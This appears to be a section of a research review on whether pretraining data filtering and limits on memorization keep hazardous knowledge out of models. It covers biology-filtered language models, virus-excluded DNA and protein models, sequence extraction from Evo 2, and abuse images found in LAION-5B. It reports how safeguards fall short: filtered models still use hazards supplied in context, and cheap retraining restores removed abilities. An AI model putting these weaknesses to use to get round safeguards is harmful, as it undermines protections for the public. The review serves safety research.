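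A model can also learn to use text it memorized earlier. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, memorize sets of 100 facts, using a single prompt wording for each set. They then trained it further with harmful questions about 50 facts from each set, and it began to use what it had memorized to answer harmful questions. The experiment doesn't show that memorized facts become dangerous without this deliberate retraining.

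### Removing a subject from a language model's training data

To keep knowledge out of a model, a developer has to remove training text about the whole subject as well as copies of particular passages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone cause harm. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the full data for some models and filtered data for others.

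The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. This eliminated 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific and instructional text. In a second version, a trained classifier was applied to the flagged documents from the final phase. It classified nearly half of them as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96 percent.

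The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each question in the original test has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50 percent, so the original test could hardly have shown what filtering removed.

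They therefore made two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and scored the probability of each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such a passage itself, so a model that has memorized nothing about a subject may still help someone who has access to the sources. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often find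 the information without the model.

In another experiment, the researchers added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting the models to know even less, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better. A test score can therefore overstate what a model knows, while an extraction rate can understate it.

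Filtering seems to work better for facts than for general behavior. In earlier work by other researchers, models trained without toxic and generally harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to produce insults or go along with a harmful request, whereas specific scientific facts come from a small share of documents that a developer can remove. They present this as a hypothesis, and they tested only one subject.

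### Removing viruses from biological models

Some developers of models trained on DNA or proteins have filtered the training data as a safeguard. Evo 2 is an open model that predicts DNA one base at a time. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, from its training data. The model predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly. The probabilities it gave to variants of proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those variants worked in laboratory tests. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an update from the model's developers, adds that the sequences it generated for proteins from disease-causing viruses were "effectively random".

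There is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare these results with, so they don't show how much of the weakness came from the filter. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison by training smaller protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on full and filtered data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11 percent of the entries). The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent).

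In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The score measured how well each ranking agreed with laboratory measurements, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). For the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged.

The filtered models still learned something about viruses. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data and 0.071 with the filtered data. About 36 percent of the improvement from size therefore remained without viral proteins in training, although the confidence interval is wide, at 13 to 60 percent. The filter left in similar proteins from other organisms, which may explain some of the gain. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between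 training runs could also affect the comparison.

Other results from the same experiment show that it matters which data is removed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. In the 650-million-weight model, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but damaged predictions of viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance with little compute, so filtering alone can't secure a model whose weights are public.

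### Long DNA sequences from memory

The closest evidence on exact recall of technical sequences also comes from Evo 2. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the model with DNA from phages (viruses that infect only bacteria) and plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria exchange). They gave it openings of 300 or 500 bases and generated about 30 continuations of 5,000 bases from each. As in the search of Stable Diffusion, they looked for prompts that kept producing nearly the same output.

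The researchers found 888 groups of at least eight nearly identical continuations from about 91,000 prompts. Of these groups, 85 matched a stretch of at least 500 bases in the training data with 99 percent identity. The longest match covered all 5,000 bases. When they accepted groups of three, they found 380 matches, so the stricter rule had missed many.

Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, which creates the same problem as near-duplicates in text. Mao and colleagues took prompts from one half of the collection and searched the other half for matches. Only 22 of the 85 groups passed stricter checks, which rejected repetitive sequences and required a match with a single record in the searched half. When the researchers also excluded matches with a near-identical counterpart in the prompt half, 11 of the 22 remained at a 99 percent cutoff and 4 at 98 percent. Most of the recall therefore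 involved sequences that had several similar versions in the training data.

Repetition seems to affect memorization of DNA much as it does memorization of text. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) planted random sequences in the training data of four DNA models, repeating some more often than others. They report that all four models showed measurable memorization and that the patterns known from language models also appear in DNA models.

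A 5,000-base DNA sequence that matches the original with 99 percent identity can contain 50 errors. A model that got each base right 99.9 percent of the time would make five errors on average and produce a perfect copy less than 1 percent of the time. Whether five errors matter depends on where they fall, because many changes to DNA have no effect while a single one can disable a gene.

### When exactness is the hard part

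Someone may understand a task in outline and still fail because they lack one exact value, sequence or working program. In that case, verbatim recall would supply what general knowledge can't, so a low extraction rate would be evidence of lower risk.

Designed phages show how hard it can be to make a working genome without copying one. Arc Institute researchers trained Evo 2 further on thousands of genomes similar to that of one well-studied phage, then used it to design new ones. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. A useful sequence therefore doesn't have to be a copy, and *From prompts to genomes* notes that generated sequences can differ substantially from known ones and still function. But about 94 percent of the designs failed, even though this phage has only 11 genes, whereas an exact copy of a natural genome would already have a working design.

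Exact recall adds little risk when the original is easy to find. A public database returns a sequence without errors, while a model may get some of it wrong. Memorization matters most when the original is no longer available or its owner restricts access, because the model may then be the easiest source. But the training data may contain few copies of such material, which makes it harder to extract. An old malicious program could be an exception if many websites once hosted it.

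Exact recall also matters less as models get better at repairing their own output. Repair is more likely to help with code, which an agent can run and correct many times, than with a biological sequence, which someone has to test in a laboratory. No direct measurements support this comparison for hazardous material.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Illegal images can cause harm before anyone trains a model on them. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* lists 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations had confirmed 1,008.

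LAION-5B has more than five billion entries, so the suspected images made up about one in 1.5 million. Gizmodo explains that the dataset is a list of links with descriptions, not the pictures themselves. Anyone who used the links to download the images would have had illegal material on their own computers. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* quotes the researchers as saying that a copy downloaded even in late 2023 would contain thousands of illegal images.

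The true number was probably higher than the audit found. The researchers used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that looks for pictures similar to known ones, so it could miss images that no one had reported. They also scanned only LAION's data, and other public datasets may contain such images, according to Fortune (2023).

LAION, the German nonprofit that maintains LAION-5B, took it offline along with an earlier dataset, LAION-400M. The Stanford researchers urged anyone who had built other training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. In 2024, LAION released the dataset again with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Removing the links doesn't change the weights of models already trained on the old version.

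The extraction studies on ordinary photographs suggest that Stable Diffusion would rarely reproduce an abuse image exactly unless the training data contained many copies of it. But a model can also generate new abuse images, which an extraction test would miss. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that a small number of real images may be enough to produce many more. Researchers also can't safely run an extraction test on the real material, since a successful extraction would create another illegal image. They have to check the training data instead, or measure copying with harmless pictures that have a similar number of duplicates.
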